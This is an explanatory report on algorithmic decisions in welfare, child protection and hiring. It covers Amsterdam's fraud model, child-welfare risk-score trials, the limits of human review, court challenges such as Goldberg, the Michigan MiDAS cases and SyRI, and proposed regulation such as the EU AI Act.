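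Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that calculated a score from 15 facts about each application and flagged anyone above 0.56. It did not use gender or nationality directly, though other facts could stand in for them. The city trained it on past investigations, more than half of which had been justified. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the training cases were very different from the applications the model would assess.

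The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. The results for the first version show why this was difficult.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

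The model looks unfair to Dutch citizens on the measure in the second row, and unfair to people without Dutch citizenship on the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch citizenship than a Dutch citizen, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

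To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew.

MIT Technology Review reported that the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

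### Why Amsterdam dropped it

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model led to more investigations than the old process and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

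Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have changed, but finds the new bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22 percent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost a fifth of the time.

The pilot was also a weak comparison, because it probably set the model against the caseworkers' earlier record, which came from different applicants. Sources disagree on this. According to the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's own description, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, fits the Lighthouse version,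 because it says that staff check applications after the model labels them.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

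In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Better test results might not have persuaded its members. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

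The city had good reason to stop, because the extra investigations came with no improvement in accuracy. But it went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. De Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed Smart Check, suggested building software to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone wrongly flagged by such a system might lose a few minutes on the phone.

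### A risk score in child protection

The best evidence on whether a score improves human decisions comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. When someone there reports possible child abuse or neglect, a team of about six social workers decides whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30 percent of cases. In the trial, the teams saw a risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

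The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not factor in the new allegation. Teams did not have to use it, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions where it was available.

Foster care is a poor measure of whether a child was in danger, because it depends on what officials decide. Grimon and Mills therefore used hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Over the following months, there were about 21 injury-related hospital visits per 100 children when the team had no score and 15 when it did, a fall of 29 percent. The margin of error is wide, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. Visits that doctors recorded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change. Visits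 for cancer and Covid, which better child protection should not affect, stayed the same, so the fall in injury visits was probably not just because families had become afraid to go to hospital.

The teams achieved this by investigating different children at every level of risk, not by investigating more families or concentrating on those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also seem to have come to less harm when the team had seen a score.

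One possible explanation comes from the teams' notes. When teams had a score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody arrangements and whether a problem was new. Because the score summed up years of records, they may have been able to think more about what the caller had just reported. The score helped mostly in complicated cases, such as those in which the team had noted that it was unsure.

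In the trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. The two rates were close when teams had the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups behind this comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that low-risk Black children came to more harm when teams investigated fewer of them, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

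No group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone, partly because state law requires some allegations to be investigated regardless of the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it would have done no better than the teams that could see the score. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, with little extra benefit.

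### Why the same kind of score can change very little

Other counties have had different results with similar tools. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports and had a score for some of them. The researchers found that a score changed the decision in only two cases, both from no investigation to further action. Workers ignored mid-range scores and usually found reasons to dismiss high scores that contradicted their own judgment.

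It may matter when teams see the score. In Douglas County, teams saw it after discussing the case and forming a view. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, they saw it after hearing the allegation but before deciding, so it could still influence their discussion. The counties also differed in other ways, so finding out whether timing matters would take a trial that varied only the timing.

In another county, a technical fault let teams see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this fault to compare decisions made with and without the score, across about 130,000 records. When teams could see the score, they investigated slightly fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive type of investigation, but they treated high-risk families no differently, and the effect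 faded over time. Vaithianathan leads the group that developed the tool in the Colorado trial, which makes this modest finding more believable.

In a second randomised trial, in Northampton County, supervisors did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. It found no evidence that access widened racial gaps. The drop in reports could mean that children were safer, but it could also be because children in foster care spend less time with the parents whom a teacher might have reported.

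### Can inconsistent decisions be fairer?

Defenders of scores often present human inconsistency as a flaw. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that it can also protect groups that would otherwise get almost nothing. In their model, each person has a level of need, and a ranking measures it with some error. When help is very scarce, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting it grows roughly in line with

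exp(*tρΔ*),

where *t* is the cut-off for getting help, *ρ* is the accuracy of the ranking, and *Δ* is the difference between the groups' average need.

Suppose two groups are the same size and their average need differs by half a standard deviation. If only 1 percent of people can get help, a perfect ranking picks members of the needier group almost four times as often as members of the other. A ranking half as accurate picks them about twice as often. If 30 percent can get help, the ratios are much closer, at about 1.8 and 1.3.

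This warning is useful when a score measures need badly, because greater precision can then turn a small error about a group into the exclusion of nearly everyone in it. But if the score measures need well, the less accurate ranking gives some of the help to people who need it less. The model also treats human error as random, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers made more mistakes about some groups than others.

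### Does a person in the loop protect anyone?

Officials often answer complaints about software by promising that a person makes the final decision, as Michigan does for SNAP. In a 2022 survey cited by Dedyaev, Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that such oversight often gives no meaningful control, and that a reviewer may make a bad result look legitimate.

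One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine without looking for evidence against it. Fear of blame can strengthen this bias. A caseworker who clears a flagged claim may have to explain herself if it turns out to be fraudulent, but if she follows the flag, she can say she relied on the computer. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score.

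The Douglas County teams were hardly deferential, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score that agreed with them. This can be dangerous when a team has underestimated the risk to a child. A family that has never had contact with child protection tends to get a low score because there is little data about it, and the team may take that score as confirmation even though it contains almost no information about the child.

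A heavy workload makes careful review harder. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. A benefits officer who has to clear 120 flags in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is enough time to read the flag but not to ring an employer about a missing payslip.

Reviewers also need enough information to know when to overrule the software. The leasing staff who turned down Mikhail Arroyo could not check the criminal record because their employer had hidden it from them. In Douglas County, workers could see the score but not what had produced it, so they guessed. Some assumed it reflected parents' criminal records, which the model did not use. A worker who overrules a score because of a wrong guess may dismiss a good warning.

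People catch some mistakes. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, cite studies in which child-welfare workers overrode scores they recognised as wrong or changed what they entered to get a different result. Michigan's investigators may have caught some too. The state later reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings MiDAS made alone and 44 percent of those that involved investigators, but it had not assigned cases at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

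### Reviewing what a language model has read

Language models make review harder in a new way, because a caseworker who relies on a model's summary may never see what it left out. Moon and colleagues tested a language model on case notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency, which worried that it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. They used the model to find notes about the goals in each family's plan. It could help show where a case was progressing or had drifted from the plan, but it missed developments that only a trained social worker would understand, and those were the cases where workers would most have wanted help.

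The study tested the model, not caseworkers using it, so it doesn't show whether they would notice the model's mistakes. An experiment could give caseworkers the same files with an accurate summary, a summary containing a planted error, or no summary, and compare their decisions. It should also record how long they took, since a tool that saves time by discouraging caseworkers from opening the file may also lead them to miss errors.

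### What useful review requires

A reviewer needs enough time to look beyond the flag, access to the evidence behind it, and the authority to overrule the software without asking the manager who bought it. Amsterdam's design met some of these conditions. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias and allowed them to send unflagged applications for investigation.

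Agencies should also record how often reviewers overrule the software, but that rate means little by itself. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 flags, 600 of which are wrong.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags overruled | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong flags overruled | 280 | 180 |
| Correct flags overruled | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong flags left standing | 320 | 420 |

Both officers overrule 30 percent of flags, but the second does no better than chance. Even the first upholds more than half of the wrong flags. To tell the two apart, an agency has to reinvestigate a random sample of their decisions, including the flags they upheld.

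A cheaper check is to add test cases with known answers to the officers' normal queue. If an agency added 50 wrongly flagged cases and its officers cleared only ten, it would know that their review offered little protection against mistakes. It could then give them more time or better evidence and repeat the test with new cases.

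## Do appeals and lawsuits put mistakes right?

A person whose caseworker upholds a wrong flag can still appeal and may be able to sue. Courts have stopped several harmful systems, but usually years after the harm began, and the money they awarded reached only some of the people affected.

### What *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare could recommend ending the payments. The recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a senior official for a review, and she could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and she could argue her case in person only afterwards.

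In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must hold a hearing before it stops welfare payments. This is required by due process, the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking away something they are entitled to. The state must give notice in time and explain its reasons. The recipient may speak, present evidence, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. An impartial official must decide using only the evidence from the hearing and say what that evidence was. The Court accepted that some ineligible people would be paid while they waited for a hearing, because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on.

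Some benefits get less protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court told judges to weigh what the person could lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Under that test, the court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing.

These rights depend on someone at the hearing being able to explain the decision. Suppose software cuts a man's home care from 36 hours a week to 24. He can question the agency's witness, but she is reading the new figure from a screen, and neither she nor the hearing officer knows how his assessment answers led to it. He can describe the help he needs but can't point to the mistake. In Arkansas, the software's failure to account for diabetes came to light only when an expert recalculated one woman's result during a court case.

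*Goldberg* quotes an earlier ruling that the government must disclose the evidence behind its case so that the person can show it is untrue. For software, that should mean disclosing at least the facts it used and the rule it applied. Judges have applied due process to modern systems, including Tennessee's Medicaid software and Missouri's phone queue, but only after someone sued.

### The weaker position of tenants and job applicants

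Constitutional due process restrains governments, so a tenant or job applicant must rely on ordinary laws to challenge a private firm. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone over a background report must first give her a copy and a description of her rights. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2024), a legal advocacy group, compared this requirement to due process protections in a court brief. A landlord only has to notify an applicant after turning him down, and neither job applicants nor rental applicants can demand a hearing.

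The explanations these laws require are also hard to check. Stewart points out that a lender can tell a rejected borrower that her debts are too high for her income without letting her see how it calculated the ratio. Discrimination law can force a company to hand over evidence, but generally only after someone has filed a lawsuit. Gig workers may be unable to sue, because many have signed contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator.

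### What 168 legal cases reveal about evidence

Stewart collected 168 challenges to automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including benefits, housing, work and policing. The table shows how they ended.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
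| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the resolved cases, 101 of 109 with some access succeeded, compared with one of 11 without it. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

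Full access meant the challengers had the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or enough similar cases to compare. Partial access meant they had outputs or could see patterns in overall results. A case counted as a success if it produced a judgment or court order for the challengers, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47. That shows consistency, but a second coder might have disagreed. The case list counts three failures as cases without access, though Stewart discusses them elsewhere as cases with access. Including them would raise the number of resolved cases without access from 11 to 14 and lower the success rate for that group only from 9 to 7 percent.

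The rule for borderline cases is a bigger problem. Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific claim, such as that the system marked down people over 50, and no access if their claim was general. People with strong cases can usually be more specific, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. At least five of the challenges that failed without access also had other reasons for failing. Three were drivers' cases that ended because of arbitration agreements, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action.

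Stewart also warns that the recorded cases may not be representative. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Companies may settle to keep damaging records private, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks sound. If lawyers take the 20 strongest of 100 complaints and win 18, we can't infer much about the other 80 from their 90 percent success rate. Stewart therefore calls the finding diagnostic and not causal. It shows where recorded challenges tend to fail, but not how many more people would win if they had the evidence.

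### A right to rerun the decision

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to the version that produced it. She could then change facts about herself up to 50 times and see whether the result changed, but she would not see the code. If a change that shouldn't matter made a large difference, she would have grounds to appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. If the organisation had not kept the old version, there would be a legal presumption in her favour.

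Stewart's examples come from hiring and housing, but the idea can be applied to a benefit debt. Suppose a cleaner earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and draws $300 a week in unemployment benefit for the other nine. The agency's software averages her pay over the full quarter, which gives $400 a week. Since that is more than her weekly benefit, the agency demands all $2,700 back.

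| What she changes | Earnings counted in each benefit week | Debt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | $400 | $2,700 |
| Her last day of work, from week 4 to week 13 | $400 | $2,700 |
| Her quarterly total, replaced by the same pay entered week by week | $0 | $0 |

The second row shows that the software ignores when she stopped working, and the third shows that the debt exists only because of averaging. She could take both results to a hearing without hiring an expert.

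Stewart's grounds for an appeal fit the third row better than the second. They mostly concern results that change when they shouldn't, such as a hiring score that rises when an applicant changes her name. Benefit software often produces the opposite error, where the result stays the same even though a relevant fact should change it, so a rule for benefits would have to cover both kinds of error.

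The proposal has other gaps. Stewart sorts fields into three levels of access but doesn't place benefits in any of them. People accused by fraud-detection systems could test them only through a licensed representative, because fraudsters might otherwise learn how to escape detection. The cleaner might then still need help, which Stewart hopes publicly funded testing services would provide. A rerun also would not have helped Missouri's applicants, who lost food aid because nobody answered the phone.

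### *Bauserman v. Michigan*

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund Michigan seized before dealing with his protest, sued in 2015 on behalf of people whom MiDAS had falsely accused. The two sides then spent seven years arguing about who could sue and for what. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* describes two rulings by the state's supreme court. In April 2019, the court limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. In July 2022, it ruled that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

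The cut-off date applied to the first seizure and excluded most of the people MiDAS had accused. Someone who first lost money in April 2015 qualified. A woman whose tax refund the state took in February 2014 got nothing from the settlement, even if the state kept taking part of her wages until the summer of 2015. At best, she got her own money back through Michigan's later review of fraud cases.

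The Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023) reports that about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused were listed as eligible claimants. About 3,200 joined the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan, or 8 percent of those accused, though some of the 40,000 had lost no money or had committed fraud. To be paid, people on the list had to return a registration form and a claim form by mid-April 2023. Some who didn't may have decided that their losses were too small to bother, but MiDAS had harmed many people because they missed a form.

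The average share for those who did join was about $6,250 before legal fees, and their lawyer said that everyone would receive more than they had lost. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge at the final hearing congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people they had been able to represent.

A separate federal lawsuit by the United Auto Workers union and others reached more people, and sooner, because it asked for changes and no damages. The Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that in the settlement, the state agreed to keep the practices it had adopted after it stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. The plaintiffs' lawyer expected more than 35,000 people to have fraud findings reversed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled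 over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The union later accused the agency of breaking an agreement to investigate suspected fraud better. Law360's *UAW Drops Claim Over Frozen Unemployment Benefits* reports that the union dropped the claim on condition that the agency take steps to comply.

Neither case prevented a similar failure. During the pandemic, Michigan again collected alleged overpayments before resolving people's protests and appeals. It agreed to pay about $55 million to settle the resulting lawsuit, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2025, according to LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has since added six advocates to a programme that gives workers and employers free help with appeals, according to its *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit*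 (2025).

### Suing officials and vendors

Other people accused by MiDAS sued the agency's officials and the companies that worked on the software. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the federal appeals court ruled for the last two officials in the case. American officials are personally liable for violating the Constitution only if earlier law had clearly forbidden what they did. *Goldberg* clearly protected people whose payments were about to stop, but the four remaining plaintiffs had finished drawing benefits before the agency accused them, and it took their money months or years later. The court found no earlier case similar enough to theirs, so it did not have to decide whether the agency's notices had been fair.

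The companies were CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, and FAST Enterprises, which built the system. Both said the state was responsible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), CSG had advised the agency to average earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The state had also relied on CSG's advice to draft a specification for software that could decide every type of issue without staff. But the agency ignored CSG's recommendation for a clearer questionnaire that told people they were suspected of fraud. FAST had promised that its letter templates would comply with the law. The judge ruled that a jury could hold both companies responsible, because wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of their work.

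The four plaintiffs settled for $180,000 before the case reached a jury, and both companies maintained that they would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The settlement was less than half a percent of the $52 million that MiDAS cost, so vendors may worry more about the ruling than the payment.

A state that sues its vendor is in a stronger position because it can point to a broken contract. Stewart lists Indiana's case against IBM as a success worth $78 million, but the money was for the state, not for the families who had lost their benefits. Tenants and job applicants have to use discrimination law instead, which brought a settlement from SafeRent and is still being tested in a case against Workday.

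### The Dutch SyRI judgment

A court in the Netherlands stopped SyRI, a system for looking for fraud, without first finding anyone it had wrongly flagged. SyRI combined records on things like work, tax, housing and benefits, and gave people points for each warning sign. Anyone above a cut-off could become the subject of a "risk report", which the government could keep for up to two years without telling them. A coalition of campaign groups sued in March 2018.

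In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that welfare fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link records to find it. But the government kept SyRI's risk model secret even from the court, so the judges could not check whether it worked or discriminated. Discrimination was a concern because officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The government said that staff looked for false positives before issuing a report, but the judges found this insufficient because the way staff made the final selection was also secret. They ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

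The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. The case took less than two years, while Bauserman's took more than eight. But nobody received compensation from it, and the judges refused to order the government to publish the risk models. People whom SyRI had flagged still could not find out why, or whether the flag was wrong.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

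Most people who lose a benefit never challenge the decision. In *Goldberg*, New York argued that holding hearings only after payments had stopped would be cheaper because few people would ask for one.

Some of the best recent figures come from health insurance. KFF, a health policy research group, reports on private Medicare plans in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). The inspector general of the US health department examined private companies that run Medicaid plans in *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023). Both counted refusals to approve treatment in advance, whether or not software was involved.

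| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Medicaid plan refusals, 2019 | About 11% | About 36% |
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | About 7% | More than 90%, in one audit |

These figures barely narrow down the true error rate. Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals, patients or their doctors appealed 117 and won about 96. The error rate would be about 10 percent if all the unappealed refusals were correct, and about 82 percent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably well between the two, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some of those who won may also have sent a document that was missing the first time, in which case the insurer's refusal was consistent with the file it had.

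The same difficulty arose in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the two sides quoted reversal rates for disability decisions from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those that people took to a later stage of appeal.

### Checking the decisions nobody appeals

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that appeals could not keep a large benefits system accurate, and that agencies should measure the quality of their decisions and correct the errors they find. Michigan's experience supports him. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, before Bauserman had sued, because staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a federal official warned the agency that a fraud decision "may not be made by an automated system". The state's review of cases nobody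 had appealed uncovered most of the false accusations.

But an agency can also monitor itself badly. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied the board that hears American veterans' appeals. For nearly 15 years, the board's lawyers checked a random 5 percent of draft decisions and told judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. Across almost 600,000 cases, the checks did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed or a court reversed the board. The researchers concluded that the board had a reason not to find many errors, because it also used the checks to report its own accuracy. An outside auditor would have less reason to be lenient.

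Agencies would still need appeals, because auditors tend to look for the mistakes they expect. It took a lawsuit to reveal that Idaho had thrown away most of the data behind its care budgets. Appeals would also do more good if agencies treated each successful one as a possible sign of similar mistakes. If the cleaner won her case because of averaging, the agency could find every other debt it had calculated from a quarterly total and recalculate those debts before collecting more money.

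## What new rules are proposed, and which have been tried?

Few laws require an agency to recheck similar cases after it loses an appeal. Most of the rules now under debate would apply earlier, before the software is in use or before a wrong decision costs anyone money. Governments have recently delayed or narrowed several of them.

| Rule | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
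| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Testing, human oversight and impact assessments | Delayed to December 2, 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide to close a gig worker's account | National laws were due by December 2, 2026 |
| Australian privacy law | Agencies and firms must disclose automated decisions | Starts December 10, 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Notice, reasons and some human review | Starts January 1, 2027 |
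| No Robot Bosses Act, United States | Limits on automated hiring and firing | A bill in Congress |

### Bans on certain uses

TechTonic Justice considers it illegitimate to use AI to decide who is eligible for benefits. No government appears to have banned the practice entirely. The EU's 2024 AI Act bans "social scoring", in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. A fraud check based on a claimant's wages would probably remain legal, because wages are relevant to the benefit.

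In 2025, New York State banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. RealPage sued, arguing that the ban violates its freedom of speech.

An older federal rule works as a partial ban on automated decisions about food aid. Only state employees hired under civil-service rules may interview SNAP applicants and decide whether they qualify. The rule did not protect families in Indiana, who lost aid under IBM's system even though the state still made the final decisions.

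The main objection to a ban is that it would also stop useful automation, such as renewing Medicaid without a form. For some visitor visas, Canada's immigration department lets software approve an applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse it. A benefits agency could adopt the same rule, though it would need enough staff to review the cases the software did not approve.

### Testing before launch

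Amanda Renteria advises trying a system in small counties first. This approach has support from both sides of the debate, since De Liban also wants agencies to vet software before relying on it.

Indiana introduced IBM's system in stages but had no rule for when to stop, so it kept adding counties while the paperwork piled up. Amsterdam stopped using its fraud model when it performed badly in the pilot. HMRC's pilot depended on experienced staff, whom the agency no longer had when it expanded the scheme. A pilot is weak evidence of how a system will perform if the agency later runs it differently.

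The pilot must also be large enough to show whether the software is causing people to lose aid. Suppose 5 percent of people normally lose their aid at renewal, and faulty software raises this to 8 percent. In a county with 2,000 renewals a month, losses would rise from about 100 to 160, far more than chance would explain. In a county with 100 renewals a month, losses would rise from about five to eight, which would happen by chance about one month in eight. An agency starting in very small counties would have to combine results from several of them or wait longer.

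A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum covers the Social Security Administration but not the states, which run Medicaid and SNAP. In 2024 the federal agriculture and health departments published guidance for states on using AI in benefits. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind that guidance in January 2025, and the guidance has since been withdrawn.

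An agency can't test for bias by comparing error rates across ethnic groups unless it knows people's ethnicity. The EU changed its law on this in July 2026. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations may use such sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data would do, but they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The same law requires every member state to have, by August 2027, a "regulatory sandbox", which is a supervised setting for testing AI before its release.

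### Impact assessments and the delay to the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to a list of high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and AI for hiring, managing workers, admitting pupils and judging creditworthiness. Before using such a system, a public body must assess which groups it could harm and how staff will oversee it. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

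These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2, 2027, as part of an effort to simplify the law (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists a separate deadline for systems used by public authorities. The original act set that deadline at August 2030 for systems already in use, so a welfare office could run an old risk score for years before it had to comply. The July amendments also let a public body reuse parts of its existing data-protection assessment, which saves work but may encourage copying.

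Canada has more experience with impact assessments. Since 2020, federal departments have had to fill in a questionnaire about each new decision system and publish the result, which places the system at one of four levels of impact. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments score their own systems, so an official who underestimates the harm also lowers the safeguards required.

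### Public registers

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. The register now lists many hundreds of systems. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check describes what the software did and which employee handled each step after it flagged someone. Michigan's claimants could not have found out as much about MiDAS. But Dutch law does not generally require public bodies to register their systems, and an entry does not show whether a system's decisions are correct.

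A duty to publish is also easy to ignore. Britain told its government departments to register their algorithms, but the Guardian reported in November 2024 that none had done so since this became mandatory. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools since 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the hiring decision and lets employers judge whether theirs do. Auditors for New York State's comptroller later examined 32 companies among which the city had found one possible violation, and they found at least 17.

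The state has narrowed the rules for its own agencies. A law that the governor signed in December 2024 would have required continuing human review of automated decisions about benefits, and an impact assessment every two years. Amendments in February 2025 replaced most of this with requirements to inventory the state's AI systems and disclose the tools it uses in hiring.

Under EU law, a provider can claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The EU nearly dropped the duty to register such systems, but the Council of the EU reports that negotiators restored it, so outsiders will at least be able to see who has claimed an exemption.

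In Australia, the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open the rules behind them to independent experts. The government accepted the recommendation and began consulting on a new legal framework in late 2024. From December 10, 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make. They will not have to explain in those policies how the software reached a particular decision, such as the size of a claimant's debt.

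### Notice and human review

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. The right does not apply when the person has explicitly consented, when a contract requires the automated decision, or when a law that includes suitable safeguards allows it.

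An organisation could once have avoided the EU's limits on fully automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's top court made this harder in 2023 when it ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a tenant-screening score that landlords routinely follow. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the limits to give organisations more room to automate decisions.

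The Platform Work Directive goes further for gig workers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform to give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker. Under such a rule, Shipt would have had to look at Sandra C.'s deliveries before closing her account. National governments had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into law, so there is no record yet of how well platforms comply.

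In the United States, the No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying primarily on automated systems to hire, fire or promote people. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office says the act would also make employers evaluate a system before using it and let employees appeal decisions to a person. A companion bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, would require independent audits for bias in fields including health care, education and work. Neither bill has become law.

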